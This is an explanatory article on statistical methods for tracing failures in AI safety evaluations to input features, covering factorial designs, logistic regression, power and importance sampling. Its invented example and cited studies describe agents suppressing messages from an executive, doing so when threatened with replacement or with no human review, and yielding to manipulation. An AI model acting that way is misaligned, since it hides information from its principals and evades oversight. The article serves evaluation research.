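# Statistical methods for finding which input features drive model failures in safety evaluations

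## What it means for a feature to drive failures

A safety evaluation runs a language model, or an agent built on one, through a set of test scenarios and counts how often it does something unsafe. The result is usually a single failure rate, which helps when comparing models but doesn't show why they fail. Two agents can both fail 6% of the time, one because its instructions sometimes conflict and the other because it loses track of long prompts, and they need different fixes. Several statistical methods can trace failures back to properties of the inputs, including experimental designs, regression models, and methods that delete part of a prompt and run it again. Most are older than language models and rely on assumptions that often don't hold for text.

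### An invented evaluation

The following evaluation and its numbers are invented. A company puts an AI agent in charge of an executive's inbox. In every test scenario, one incoming message criticises a project the executive is about to approve. The agent should pass the message on, and the run counts as a failure if the agent suppresses it.

The testers can switch six things on or off: a conflict between the agent's assigned goal and the executive's wishes, a threat to replace the agent, a notice that a human will review its actions, an instruction to act independently, an explicit rule against hiding messages, and a deadline. They can also pad the prompt with irrelevant mail to any length between 300 and 3,000 words. They set each feature at random, independently of the rest. The agent fails in 10% of the scenarios with the goal conflict and 2% of those without it. Half the scenarios contain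 the conflict, so the overall failure rate is 6%.

Real evaluations have used setups similar to this example. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments at the UK AI Security Institute. In one, an assistant selects workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The team varied 12 properties of the environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models.

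In the inbox example, the six switches and the prompt length are *features*, meaning stated properties of an input. The *judge* is whoever or whatever labels each output, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. It can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The *failure rate* of one particular input x is the probability of a 1 over repeated runs of that input:

p(x) = Pr(the judge labels the output 1, given input x)

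Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call p(x) the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They point out that a single output gives only a yes or a no, while the underlying probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and they found many queries with rates above zero but below 1%. Because the judge assigns the labels, p(x) depends on both the agent and the judge, and a careless judge can change it even when the agent stays the same. The 10%, 2% and 6% above are averages of p(x) over groups of scenarios.

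A *driver* is a feature whose deliberate change alters the failure rate. Its *main effect* is the average change, taken over the values of all the other features. For the goal conflict that is 8 percentage points. Averages can mislead, though. Suppose the results look like this once the testers separate out the scenarios with human review:

| | No goal conflict | Goal conflict | Effect of the conflict |
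|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 2% | 16% | +14 points |
| Human review | 2% | 4% | +2 points |
| Average | 2% | 10% | +8 points |

The main effect is still 8 points, but neither row shows an effect of that size. When one feature's effect depends on the value of another, the two features have an *interaction*. A company that saw only the average might focus on removing goal conflicts, even though adding a notice of human review would prevent most of the harm they cause.

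Interactions also mean that a feature can be relevant even if its main effect is zero. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) calls an input irrelevant only if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other inputs. By that definition, a deadline that added 3 points under human review and subtracted 3 points without review would be relevant, although its main effect would average out to zero.

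Testing every combination directly takes many runs. Six switches give 64 combinations, and testing each at ten prompt lengths, with 500 runs per length, takes 320,000 runs. Analysts therefore often fit a *surrogate*, a statistical model of the results they already have that takes little compute to run, and query it instead of the agent. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) studied a ten-parameter model of how materials behave under load. Their surrogate needed about 1,000 runs to match an analysis that used two million runs of the model itself. However, that model always returns the same answer for the same input, and a language model agent generally does not, so the reduction in runs may be smaller for an agent.

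### Points or odds

There are two common ways to put a number on the goal conflict. The difference in rates is 10% minus 2%, or 8 points. The *odds ratio* compares odds, where the odds of failure are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing:

(0.10 / 0.90) ÷ (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 5.4

The difference is the better summary for counting consequences. If the conflict appeared in 10,000 scenarios that would otherwise lack it, the executive would miss about 800 more messages. Calculating that number from an odds ratio of 5.4 also requires the starting rate.

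Odds ratios work better than percentage-point differences when the starting rates vary, as they do across models and environments. Järviniemi and colleagues argue this by comparing a change from 1% to 5% with one from 50% to 54%. Both are four points, but the first is a far larger relative change, and the odds ratios (about 5.2 and 1.2) reflect that. Going from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds in each case.

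The main practical problem with odds ratios is that people read them as ratios of rates. The two are close when failures are rare. In the inbox example, the rates differ by a factor of 5 and the odds by a factor of 5.4. But if the failure rate starts at 50%, an odds ratio of 5.4 raises it only to about 84%. Thompson, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials*, describe the same misreading in medicine, where reporting guidelines recommend giving both a relative and an absolute measure.

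A less familiar problem is that odds ratios do not average properly. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* defines a measure as collapsible if its overall value equals a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Differences in rates are collapsible, but odds ratios can fail to be. Suppose the goal conflict raises the failure rate of a much more failure-prone agent from 10% to 50% without a threat of replacement, and from 50% to 90% with one. The odds ratio is 9 in both groups. If the groups are of equal size, the pooled rate rises from 30% to 70%, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4 (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). The difference in rates is 40 points in each group and in the pooled data. *Making apples from oranges* explains that even in an ideal randomised trial of any size, the odds ratio changes when the analyst adds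 another feature that is associated with the outcome. Two teams with the same data can therefore publish different odds ratios because one included more features in its regression.

The simplest way to avoid misleading readers is to report the failure rates with and without the feature. A reader who knows that the rate rose from 2% to 10% can calculate both the difference and the ratio.

### Smooth and noisy

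Every method for finding drivers has to assume something about the shape of p(x) and about the scatter of individual results around it.

The same input can pass once and fail the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. This scatter is called *noise*. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests twenty times each on four small open models, at several settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A judge model marked each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests did not get the same label all twenty times. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely word, 5–12% of requests changed label across five runs. Some of this variation came from the judge and not from the tested models. Larger models might be steadier,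 but few evaluators could safely assume there is no noise.

If the inbox agent has a true failure rate of 10% on a scenario, it will pass twenty runs in a row about 12% of the time, compared with about 67% if the rate is 2%. Twenty runs of one scenario are therefore a poor way to tell these rates apart, and an analyst can identify drivers only by pooling many runs.

The failure rate p(x) is *smooth* if similar inputs have similar rates, so that the rate at 1,000 words is a good guide to the rate at 1,010. Surrogates depend on smoothness because without it, test results couldn't be used to estimate the failure rates of untested inputs nearby. Yes/no features have no intermediate values, so smoothness has a looser meaning for them: scenarios that share most of their features tend to fail at similar rates.

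Whether p(x) is smooth depends a good deal on how the analyst describes x. The evidence suggests that it may not be smooth over raw text. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. These are extreme cases and concern benchmark accuracy, so they may overstate the problem for safety evaluations. Järviniemi and colleagues tried eight names for the tag in which models were to write their reasoning and found very small effects on unsanctioned behaviour.

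Consistent differences between similar prompts are easy to mistake for noise. Suppose testers write the same inbox scenario in two ways, and the agent reliably fails more often on one of them. In a table with seven columns, one per feature, the two wordings have identical rows, so the gap between them looks like random scatter. Testers can average it out only by adding more wordings, because rerunning the same prompts reproduces the gap.

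### Predicting, changing and explaining

People who ask what drives failures may want to know which feature predicts them, which feature would change the failure rate if altered, or which feature caused a particular failure. Dawid and Musio (2021) draw these distinctions in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, using a lawsuit over the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Forecasting whether a patient who takes the drug will develop diabetes is purely statistical. Deciding whether she should take it requires knowing the drug's effects. It is harder still to establish that the drug caused diabetes she already has.

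Prediction requires only a reasonably representative set of results and a model that fits them. For example, Larsen used a logistic regression (a standard model for yes/no outcomes) to predict which requests would get unstable labels from surface features such as word count and average word length. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Such predictions could help an evaluator choose which prompts to run more often. They give no reason to think that shortening a prompt would make the evaluated model steadier, and Larsen presents the analysis as exploratory.

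The inbox example shows how prompt length could predict failures even if changing it would not prevent them. Suppose the testers had been less careful, and 80% of the long prompts contained a goal conflict, compared with 20% of the short ones, because a goal conflict takes several paragraphs to describe. Long prompts would then fail 8.4% of the time and short ones 3.6%, even if adding irrelevant mail to a prompt had no effect on failures.

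To learn how changing a feature would affect failures, an analyst needs a designed experiment, in which the testers set the features themselves and vary them independently. Logistic regression on the results then estimates the effects of those changes. How to interpret the two other main ways of ranking features also depends on how the data were collected. Automatic relevance determination scores a feature by how quickly a fitted function changes along it, and variance-based indices divide the variation in a fitted function's output among the features. Both rankings concern the causes of failure if the data came from an experiment, but only the prediction of failure if the data came from prompts that happened to be available.

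Determining whether a feature caused a particular failure requires comparing that run with what would have happened without the feature. Suppose an agent suppressed a message in a scenario with a goal conflict. About 100 of 1,000 such runs fail, and about 20 would fail without the conflict. So at most 20 of the 100 failures would have occurred anyway, and the probability that the conflict caused this one is at least 0.8. In general, the lower bound is 1 − 1/R, where R is the failure rate with the feature divided by the rate without it. The probability could be as high as 1, because the 20 runs that would fail without the conflict might all be runs that succeed with it. Dawid and Musio derive these bounds by assuming that the case resembles those used to estimate the rates, and that the presence of the feature gives no additional information about how the case would respond to it.

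More data will not necessarily close the gap between 0.8 and 1. Part of the gap depends on what "the same run without the conflict" means. If the imagined rerun uses new randomness, and the scenarios are otherwise alike, the answer is 0.98, the probability of passing when there is no conflict. If it keeps the same randomness, so that every run that fails without the conflict also fails with it, the answer is 0.8. In Dawid and Musio's view, the analyst has to choose what to hold fixed, and that choice cannot be determined from the data. Evidence about intermediate steps, which for an agent might include its written reasoning, can narrow the range, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that the improvement can be modest even under ideal conditions.

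Masking is the practical tool for studying individual cases. It involves removing or replacing part of a prompt and running it again many times to measure how that prompt's failure rate changes. This is a narrower goal than finding what caused a particular past failure, but it is achievable.

### Where the methods come from

Ronald Fisher formalised the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s, and *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces the study of engineering and scientific simulators back to that work. As computers became faster in the 1980s, researchers could run a simulator on thousands of random combinations of inputs. Modellers of nuclear waste disposal held joint benchmark exercises, and in 1993 Ilya Sobol' published the variance-based indices now named after him. Relevance determination developed separately, in neural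 network research. According to Cai, David MacKay devised it in the early 1990s and used it to win a 1993 energy-forecasting competition against a field of roughly 150. Radford Neal then showed that a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens, which let researchers apply relevance determination to Gaussian processes. Evaluators of language models have adopted these methods more recently, and so far have mostly used regression. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, proposes regression models for benchmark results that allow for differences in difficulty between test items. Järviniemi and colleagues combined logistic regression with independently varied features to study unsanctioned behaviour.

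## Choosing the features and the prompts to run

### Setting features or measuring them

The inbox testers set their features themselves. Many analysts instead start from existing prompts, such as a public benchmark or logs of real use, then measure features by counting words or asking a language model to label each prompt's tone.

Measured features are easy to collect, and they are the only option for failures that have already happened. But as the example of long prompts showed, they can predict failures without causing them. Prompts that differ in tone usually also differ in topic, length and author, and analysts can adjust only for differences they have measured. When testers set a feature at random, it is unrelated to everything else in the scenario, including things nobody measured. If the failure rates then differ by more than chance would explain, changing the feature caused the difference.

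But switching on a feature may also change other things about the prompt. Adding a goal conflict, for example, makes the prompt longer, so testers can insert an equally long passage about an uncontroversial decision whenever the conflict is off. They can also write several versions of the conflict so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Järviniemi and colleagues drew the disputed goal at random from a set of eight.

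Some features do not fit some scenarios. For example, the same team could not build a goal conflict into its spam-filter environment. It thought the main obstacle to building more varied environments was having to fit 12 features into each one. Testers who want results that hold across many situations may have to test fewer features.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most natural experiment changes one feature of a baseline scenario at a time. With six on/off features, that makes seven versions, including the baseline. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents act safely when they face risks, varies its scenarios this way. When the testers removed human oversight from scenarios that agents had handled safely, the agents acted unsafely in 45 of 86, compared with 14 of 78 when the testers changed the scale of the risk.

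Such comparisons are easy to understand, but they miss interactions. Suppose the inbox testers start with no goal conflict and no human review, where the agent fails 2% of the time. Adding only the conflict raises the rate to 16%, and adding only review leaves it at 2%, so they conclude that review does nothing. They never run a scenario with both, so they miss that review cuts the failure rate from 16% to 4% when there is a conflict.

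A *full factorial* design avoids this by running every combination. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) combined two system instructions, one stressing truth and one stressing user satisfaction, with four kinds of manipulative phrasing, each switched on or off. That gave 32 versions of each multiple-choice question. They suggested a wrong answer to the model and recorded whether it gave in. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, telling the model to accept the user's description of reality had an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. But the published coefficients imply that this phrasing multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 under the truth instruction and cut them by more than half under the satisfaction instruction. Researchers who changed one feature at a time would have found the phrasing either harmful or protective, depending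 on which instruction they started with.

### How many runs

Suppose the testers want to know whether a feature doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the feature has no effect (a two-sided 5% test), and want an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real (80% power). A standard approximation gives the number of runs they need with the feature, and again without it:

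runs per level ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula gives about 2,300 runs per level. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. The number of failures matters more than the number of runs. In all three cases, the testers should expect roughly 20 failures without the feature and 40 with it.

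Six separate experiments with 2,300 runs per level would take 27,600 runs. Changing one feature at a time from a shared baseline would take 16,100. A full factorial needs only 4,600 for all six features, or about 72 runs of each combination. Those runs split evenly on every feature, including the goal conflict, the threat and human review. The threat is present in half the runs with the goal conflict and half the runs without it, so its average effect cancels out when the two groups are compared.

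Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. The standard error, which is the typical size of an estimate's random error, is about twice as large for the difference between a feature's effects in two settings as for its main effect. Detecting a difference of the same size as the main effect therefore takes about four times as many runs. In the inbox example, the testers would need about 270 runs in total to detect the conflict's 8-point main effect and about 460 to detect the 12-point difference between its effects with and without review. The increase is less than fourfold because the difference is larger than the main effect.

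### Running a fraction of the combinations

Sixty-four combinations may be too many if testers have to write each scenario by hand. A *fractional factorial* design uses a carefully chosen subset. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) explains how to construct one, using a method that tests six switches with 16 combinations.

Code each switch as +1 when on and −1 when off. The testers write out all 16 combinations of goal conflict, threat, human review and the instruction to act independently. They then set the remaining two switches by multiplication:

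rule against hiding = conflict × threat × review

deadline = threat × review × independence

The rule switch is therefore on when exactly one or all three of the conflict, threat and review switches are on. Each switch is still on in half the combinations, and no two switches are correlated.

The cost is that some effects become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call *aliasing*. Multiply both sides of the first equation by threat. Threat times itself is always +1, so threat × rule = conflict × review. These two interactions have the same pattern of plus and minus signs across all 16 combinations, and no amount of data from this design can separate them. The full list for pairs of features is:

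| Interaction | Cannot be told apart from |
|---|---|
| Conflict × threat | Review × rule |
| Conflict × review | Threat × rule |
| Conflict × independence | Rule × deadline |
| Conflict × deadline | Independence × rule |
| Conflict × rule | Threat × review; independence × deadline |
| Threat × independence | Review × deadline |
| Threat × deadline | Review × independence |

Main effects are aliased only with interactions of three or more features. For example, the main effect of conflict is aliased with interactions among other features, such as independence × rule × deadline. Woods and Lewis report substantial evidence from physical experiments that such higher-order interactions tend to be small, but it's less clear that this holds for language models. Smaller fractions can be riskier. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) gives an example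 with three features tested in four combinations, where each main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other two.

If the inbox testers found an interaction between conflict and review, it might actually come from an interaction between threat and the rule. To find out, they could run the same 16 combinations again with the rule setting reversed in each. Alternatively, they could run the 32 combinations in which an even number of switches are on, which separates all 15 pairwise interactions from each other and from the main effects.

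Fractional designs save less in language model evaluations than in factory experiments. If a program assembles prompts from a template, 4,600 runs cost about the same whether they cover 16 combinations or 64, so there is little reason to accept the aliasing that a fraction introduces. A fraction is more useful when each combination is expensive to test. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional prompt components, such as a role or a request to check the answer, using exactly three at a time. It ran 21 of the 455 possible combinations, each on the same 200 maths problems.

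### Drawing every feature at random

Full factorials become impractical when features have many values. The 12 features in the propensity study have between two and eight values each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues drew the value of every feature at random for each run, independently of the others. This keeps the main advantage of a factorial, which is that each run contributes to the estimate for every feature. It also works for continuous features like prompt length. Features will be slightly correlated by chance, but with 1,000 runs the typical correlation between two features is about 0.03.

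A feature's settings can have unequal probabilities. The propensity study included a goal conflict in 75% of runs and human oversight in 25%, because the researchers expected those settings to produce more failures. A 75/25 split needs about a third more runs than an even split for the same precision, if results vary about as much on both sides, but may still be worthwhile if failures are otherwise too rare to study.

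Uneven probabilities also change the meaning of a main effect. In the inbox example, human review has an effect of −12 points when the scenario contains a conflict and no effect otherwise. Its average effect is therefore −6 points if half the scenarios contain a conflict and −9 points if three quarters do. Both averages are correct, so a report should say how often each feature appeared.

### Repeating a prompt or adding a new one

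The calculations above assume that every run uses a fresh scenario. Testers often reuse scenarios, and then the variance of the estimated failure rate (its standard error squared) is:

(between-prompt variance) / n + (within-prompt variance) / (nr)

Here n is the number of prompts and r is the number of runs per prompt. The between-prompt variance measures how much the true failure rate differs from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt variance measures how much results vary across runs of the same prompt. Running each prompt more times reduces only the second term, while adding new prompts reduces both.

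Suppose the inbox agent's failure rate averages 6% and varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points. The between-prompt variance is then 0.01 and the within-prompt variance is about 0.046. There are several ways to spend 1,000 runs:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.75 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 points |

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves the general result for its own estimator: when the total number of responses is fixed, one response per prompt is best. This assumes that new prompts are free and unlimited. If they are not, the best number of runs per prompt is roughly the square root of (cost of a new prompt ÷ cost of a run) × (within-prompt variance ÷ between-prompt variance). If writing and checking an inbox scenario costs as much as 20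 runs, and within-prompt variance is five times between-prompt variance, the testers should run each scenario about ten times.

Evidence from benchmarks mostly favours new prompts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. Its procedure for allocating a budget therefore used all 200 available questions before trying new wordings.

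However, the new prompts have to be really different, because a thousand inbox scenarios that share one plot may provide little evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths problems made by changing the details of a template. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success rates. Coding tasks from the same software repository were much less alike, and repositories typically accounted for about 3% of the variance. Scenarios for a safety evaluation could fall anywhere in this range, so testers should run a pilot to estimate how similar theirs are.

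The calculation changes somewhat when the aim is to measure a feature's effect. If the testers run each scenario both with and without the goal conflict, differences in the scenarios' overall failure rates cancel out. The remaining variation between prompts is in the effect itself, and it may be smaller. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance of such differences and reaches the same conclusion about repeats. The analysis still has to treat runs of the same scenario as related. An and colleagues did this by clustering their standard errors by question.

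An analyst who cares about individual prompts needs to run each one repeatedly. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 safety prompts on four models, first three times each and then up to 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts passed every run after the additional runs, partly because a prompt that rarely fails will usually pass three runs by luck. The drop doesn't mean that three runs per prompt give a biased average. Broadwater found diminishing returns after 20 to 50 runs per prompt.

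Estimating the two variances also requires some repeats. A sensible plan is to repeat a small random subset of prompts and use the remaining runs for new ones.

### When the runs come from a search for failures

Random scenarios may produce too few failures to study, so evaluators often search for them. They might use an automated attacker to keep rewriting prompts that nearly caused a failure, or a surrogate model to choose the next prompt, as in Bayesian red teaming. The results then overrepresent situations where failures seemed likely. Suppose a search puts a goal conflict in 90% of inbox scenarios instead of the intended 50%. The observed failure rate will be 9.2%, although the true average is 6%.

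Estimated effects can also be wrong. If the search mostly pairs goal conflicts with no human review, the conflict's apparent effect will be close to 14 points instead of 8, because the search has correlated two features that the testers would otherwise have varied independently.

*Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each run:

weight = (probability of the scenario in the intended population) / (probability that the search would choose it)

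In the 90% example, runs with a conflict get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and runs without one get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted failure rate is 0.9 × 10% × 0.56 + 0.1 × 2% × 5, which equals the correct 6%.

Weighting removes the bias but can make the estimate noisier. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, warn that a badly chosen search can do worse than ordinary random sampling. In the 90% search, for example, the few runs without a conflict get such large weights that the variance is about 30% higher than if the testers had drawn scenarios at the intended rates. Putting the conflict in 70% of scenarios would instead reduce the variance by about 14%.

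The method needs a known sampling probability for every run, and the search must have some chance of reaching every scenario that could fail. When a search changes as it learns, Renganathan and Booth, who work on engineering simulators, divide by the average of all the sampling distributions used, weighted by the number of draws from each. They also keep drawing some inputs from the original population so the search does not overlook a region. These requirements are easy to meet if a program switches listed features on and off with recorded probabilities, but very hard if another language model writes the attacks, because nobody knows how likely a given text would be in ordinary use. In that case, it is safer to use the search only to suggest features and then to estimate their effects on a new random sample.

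### Circular analysis

Using the same search to find failures and to explain them is *circular analysis*. Suppose the testers write 50 versions of a scenario in which the company threatens to replace the agent. All 50 have a true failure rate of 5%, and the threat has no effect. The testers run each version 20 times. Each version fails once on average, but the worst of the 50 will usually fail three to five times. Suppose the worst version fails four times, an apparent rate of 20%. The testers then remove the threat from that version and run it another 20 times. They should expect one failure, a rate of 5%, and may conclude that the threat added 15 percentage points.

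They would have seen the same drop if they had left the threat in, because they chose this version partly because bad luck had made its results worse, and the luck didn't repeat. This is *regression to the mean*. It can also make failures appear to increase. *AURA-Eval* counted how many originally safe scenarios became unsafe after a change, but some scenarios that passed by luck would fail on a second attempt without any change. If the originals had a true failure rate of 18%, for instance, chance alone could account for the 14 flips in 78 after the change in scale. The 45 flips in 86 after the removal of oversight are harder to explain by chance. Rerunning the unchanged originals would show how many flips to expect from noise.

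Fresh runs remove the effect of luck but not every problem with selection. Testers who rewrite a scenario until it produces failures with a threat may find wording that does cause failures, but only when combined with that particular threat. Removing the threat would then lower the failure rate, but so might almost any other edit, so the drop would be weak evidence that the agent responds to threats in general.

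The first environments in the UK AI Security Institute's propensity study typically produced no failures, so Järviniemi and colleagues rewrote some of them extensively. They tested each rewrite on randomly drawn combinations of features and looked for changes that raised the average failure rate across those combinations. A rewrite that caused failures only alongside a threat would raise this average less than one that caused failures with or without a threat. They also tested rewrites on randomly drawn models, so that the environments would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses and make it look worse than the others.

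The first precaution was incomplete because the random draws were uneven. Goal conflicts appeared in 75% of the draws, so the researchers got more feedback about rewrites that worked with a conflict than about those that worked without one. They acknowledge that this could make failure rates too low for the less common settings, which would exaggerate the conflict's effect, but they do not consider it a major limitation. Equal probabilities during the rewriting stage would have avoided the imbalance but produced fewer failures. Even with both precautions, the environments are not typical of ordinary use, because the researchers selected them for producing failures.

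## Estimating effects with logistic regression

After the runs, the analyst has a table with one row per run, one column per feature and a final column of 0s and 1s recording whether the run failed. *Logistic regression* uses this table to estimate the effects of all the features at once. It corrects for chance correlations between features, and it can handle runs from several agents and continuous features such as prompt length.

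### The model

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p is the failure rate, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of failure. Each x is a feature, coded 1 when on and 0 when off. The intercept b₀ is the log odds when every x is zero, and each other coefficient is the amount its feature adds to the log odds. Raising e to the power of a feature's coefficient gives that feature's odds ratio.

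Software fits the model by searching for the coefficients that make the observed results most probable. Any set of coefficients gives each run a probability p of failing. The *likelihood* is the product of p for every run that failed and 1 − p for every run that passed, and the software adjusts the coefficients to maximize its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*.

With one on/off feature, the answer can be worked out by hand. Suppose 50 of 500 inbox runs fail with the goal conflict, and 10 of 500 fail without it. The intercept is log(10/490), or −3.89, and the coefficient is log((50/450) ÷ (10/490)), or 1.69, which is an odds ratio of 5.4. The standard error of the coefficient is

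√(1/50 + 1/450 + 1/10 + 1/490) ≈ 0.35

so the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2.7 to 10.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 1/10, the term for the ten failures without the conflict. More runs with the conflict would barely narrow the interval.

For a continuous feature, the coefficient depends on the unit. If length has a coefficient of 0.2 per thousand words, every extra thousand words multiplies the odds by 1.22, and going from 300 to 3,000 words multiplies them by 1.7. The model assumes that log odds change linearly with length. If the agent failed most often on medium-length prompts, the coefficient could be close to zero even though length mattered. An analyst who suspects this can divide length into bands and give each band its own coefficient.

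Yes/no features and features with several separate values need no assumption about smoothness. The propensity study set its scenarios on eight dates and gave each date its own coefficient, so the result for July 2025 didn't affect the estimate for October 2025. However, the regression can't estimate the effect of a value that wasn't tested.

The model assumes that effects are additive on the log-odds scale, so a feature multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the other features are. An odds ratio of 5.4 raises a failure rate of 2% to about 10%, and a rate of 10% to about 38%. The second increase is more than three times the first in percentage points, but the two are equal on the log-odds scale, where there is no interaction. Whether two features interact can therefore depend on the scale.

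Basic logistic regression also assumes that runs with the same features are like independent tosses of the same coin. Repeated runs of one prompt violate this because they share its wording. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than coin tosses would, especially for agents. Standard errors that ignore this extra variation will be too small.

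### Adding interactions

In the inbox example, human review prevents most of the failures that the goal conflict causes and has no effect otherwise. A regression without an interaction can't represent this. With a very large number of runs, divided equally among the four combinations, it would give these estimates:

| Scenario | True failure rate | Estimate without an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict, no review | 2% | 3.1% |
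| Conflict only | 16% | 14.9% |
| Review only | 2% | 0.9% |
| Conflict and review | 4% | 5.1% |

The estimates have the right average for each feature. But the odds ratio of 0.30 for review suggests that adding a review notice cuts the odds of failure by 70% in every scenario, including those where it has no effect.

To allow for the interaction, the analyst adds a column that is 1 only when both features are on:

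log odds = −3.89 + 2.23 × conflict + 0 × review − 1.52 × conflict × review

The conflict now has an odds ratio of 9.3 without review and 2.0 with review. Detecting this interaction takes about 1,840 runs on the log-odds scale, compared with 460 on the percentage-point scale, because the two groups with 2% failure rates contain so few failures.

Once the regression includes an interaction, the coefficient of 2.23 is the conflict's effect only when there is no review. Readers can easily mistake such a coefficient for an average effect. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested four models on adversarial prompts, some with images and some with text only. The regression includes an interaction between prompt format and model, with GPT-4o as the reference, so the coefficient of 2.39 for text-only prompts, an odds ratio of about 11, is the effect for GPT-4o alone.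 The paper nevertheless gives this coefficient when stating that text-only prompts were more successful overall. Adding the interaction terms gives 1.16 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.18 for Pixtral 12B and −1.00 for Qwen VL Plus. The average across the four models is about 0.7, an odds ratio of about 2.

### Several models and environments

Evaluators often want one estimate of a feature's effect across several models and environments, which may have very different baseline failure rates. The usual solution is to give each combination of model and environment its own intercept but use the same feature coefficients for all of them. A single intercept would tend to pull the odds ratios towards 1, as happened earlier, when pooling two groups reduced an odds ratio from 9 to 5.4.

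An analyst can estimate each intercept separately, or treat the intercepts as draws from a common distribution and estimate how widely they vary. The second approach, called *mixed-effects* or *multilevel* regression, pulls each intercept towards the average, most strongly where there are few runs. For example, an environment with two failures in five runs might have an estimated failure rate well below 40% if similar environments rarely produce failures. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend this *partial pooling* for evaluations with few runs and provide software for it. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty and found that multilevel regression gave the most stable results on an agent benchmark.

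Separate intercepts let the starting failure rate vary between environments, but not the effect of a feature. If a goal conflict matters a lot in one environment and not at all in another, a shared coefficient will fall in between, and its interval may be misleadingly narrow. The regression can also let the effects vary. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as more principled than their own approach, but they did not use it because it would have needed many more environments than they could build.

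### When a feature value has no failures

Suppose 40 of 500 inbox runs fail without the rule against hiding messages, and none of 500 fail with it. Lowering the rule's coefficient always makes these results slightly more probable, so the best-fitting coefficient is minus infinity. Software may stop at a large negative number and report an enormous standard error. This problem, called *separation*, can also involve a combination of features, even if each value of each feature has some failures.

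One response is to drop the feature. *Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) reports that most methods in econometrics do this, and warns against it. In the inbox example, dropping the feature would remove the most effective safeguard from the analysis.

A better response is to add a penalty for extreme coefficients, or equivalently a *prior*, a probability distribution describing which coefficients are plausible before seeing the data. The statistician David Firth proposed a widely used penalty in 1993. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) credits him and Ioannis Kosmidis with proving that the resulting estimates are always finite. For a single on/off feature, Firth's method is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a pass to each group. The odds of failure with the rule are then 0.5/500.5, the odds without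 it are 40.5/460.5, and the odds ratio is about 1/88.

Another option is a *ridge* penalty, which corresponds to normal priors centred on zero. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) notes that analysts usually leave the intercept out of this penalty so that the predicted rates are right on average. They also need to put continuous features on a common scale, or the strength of the penalty will depend on whether they measure length in words or thousands of words.

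The propensity study used normal priors with a standard deviation of 1 for each value of a feature. Järviniemi and colleagues call their priors uninformative, but under them the odds ratio between two values of a feature has a 95% chance of being between 1/16 and 16. With the inbox data, the most probable coefficients under these priors give an odds ratio of about 1/25, more than three times Firth's estimate. Both estimates are reasonable. With zero failures in 500 runs, the failure rate with the rule is probably below about 0.6%, so the odds ratio is probably below 1/14, but how far below depends mostly on the prior. A report should therefore give the raw counts next to any such estimate.

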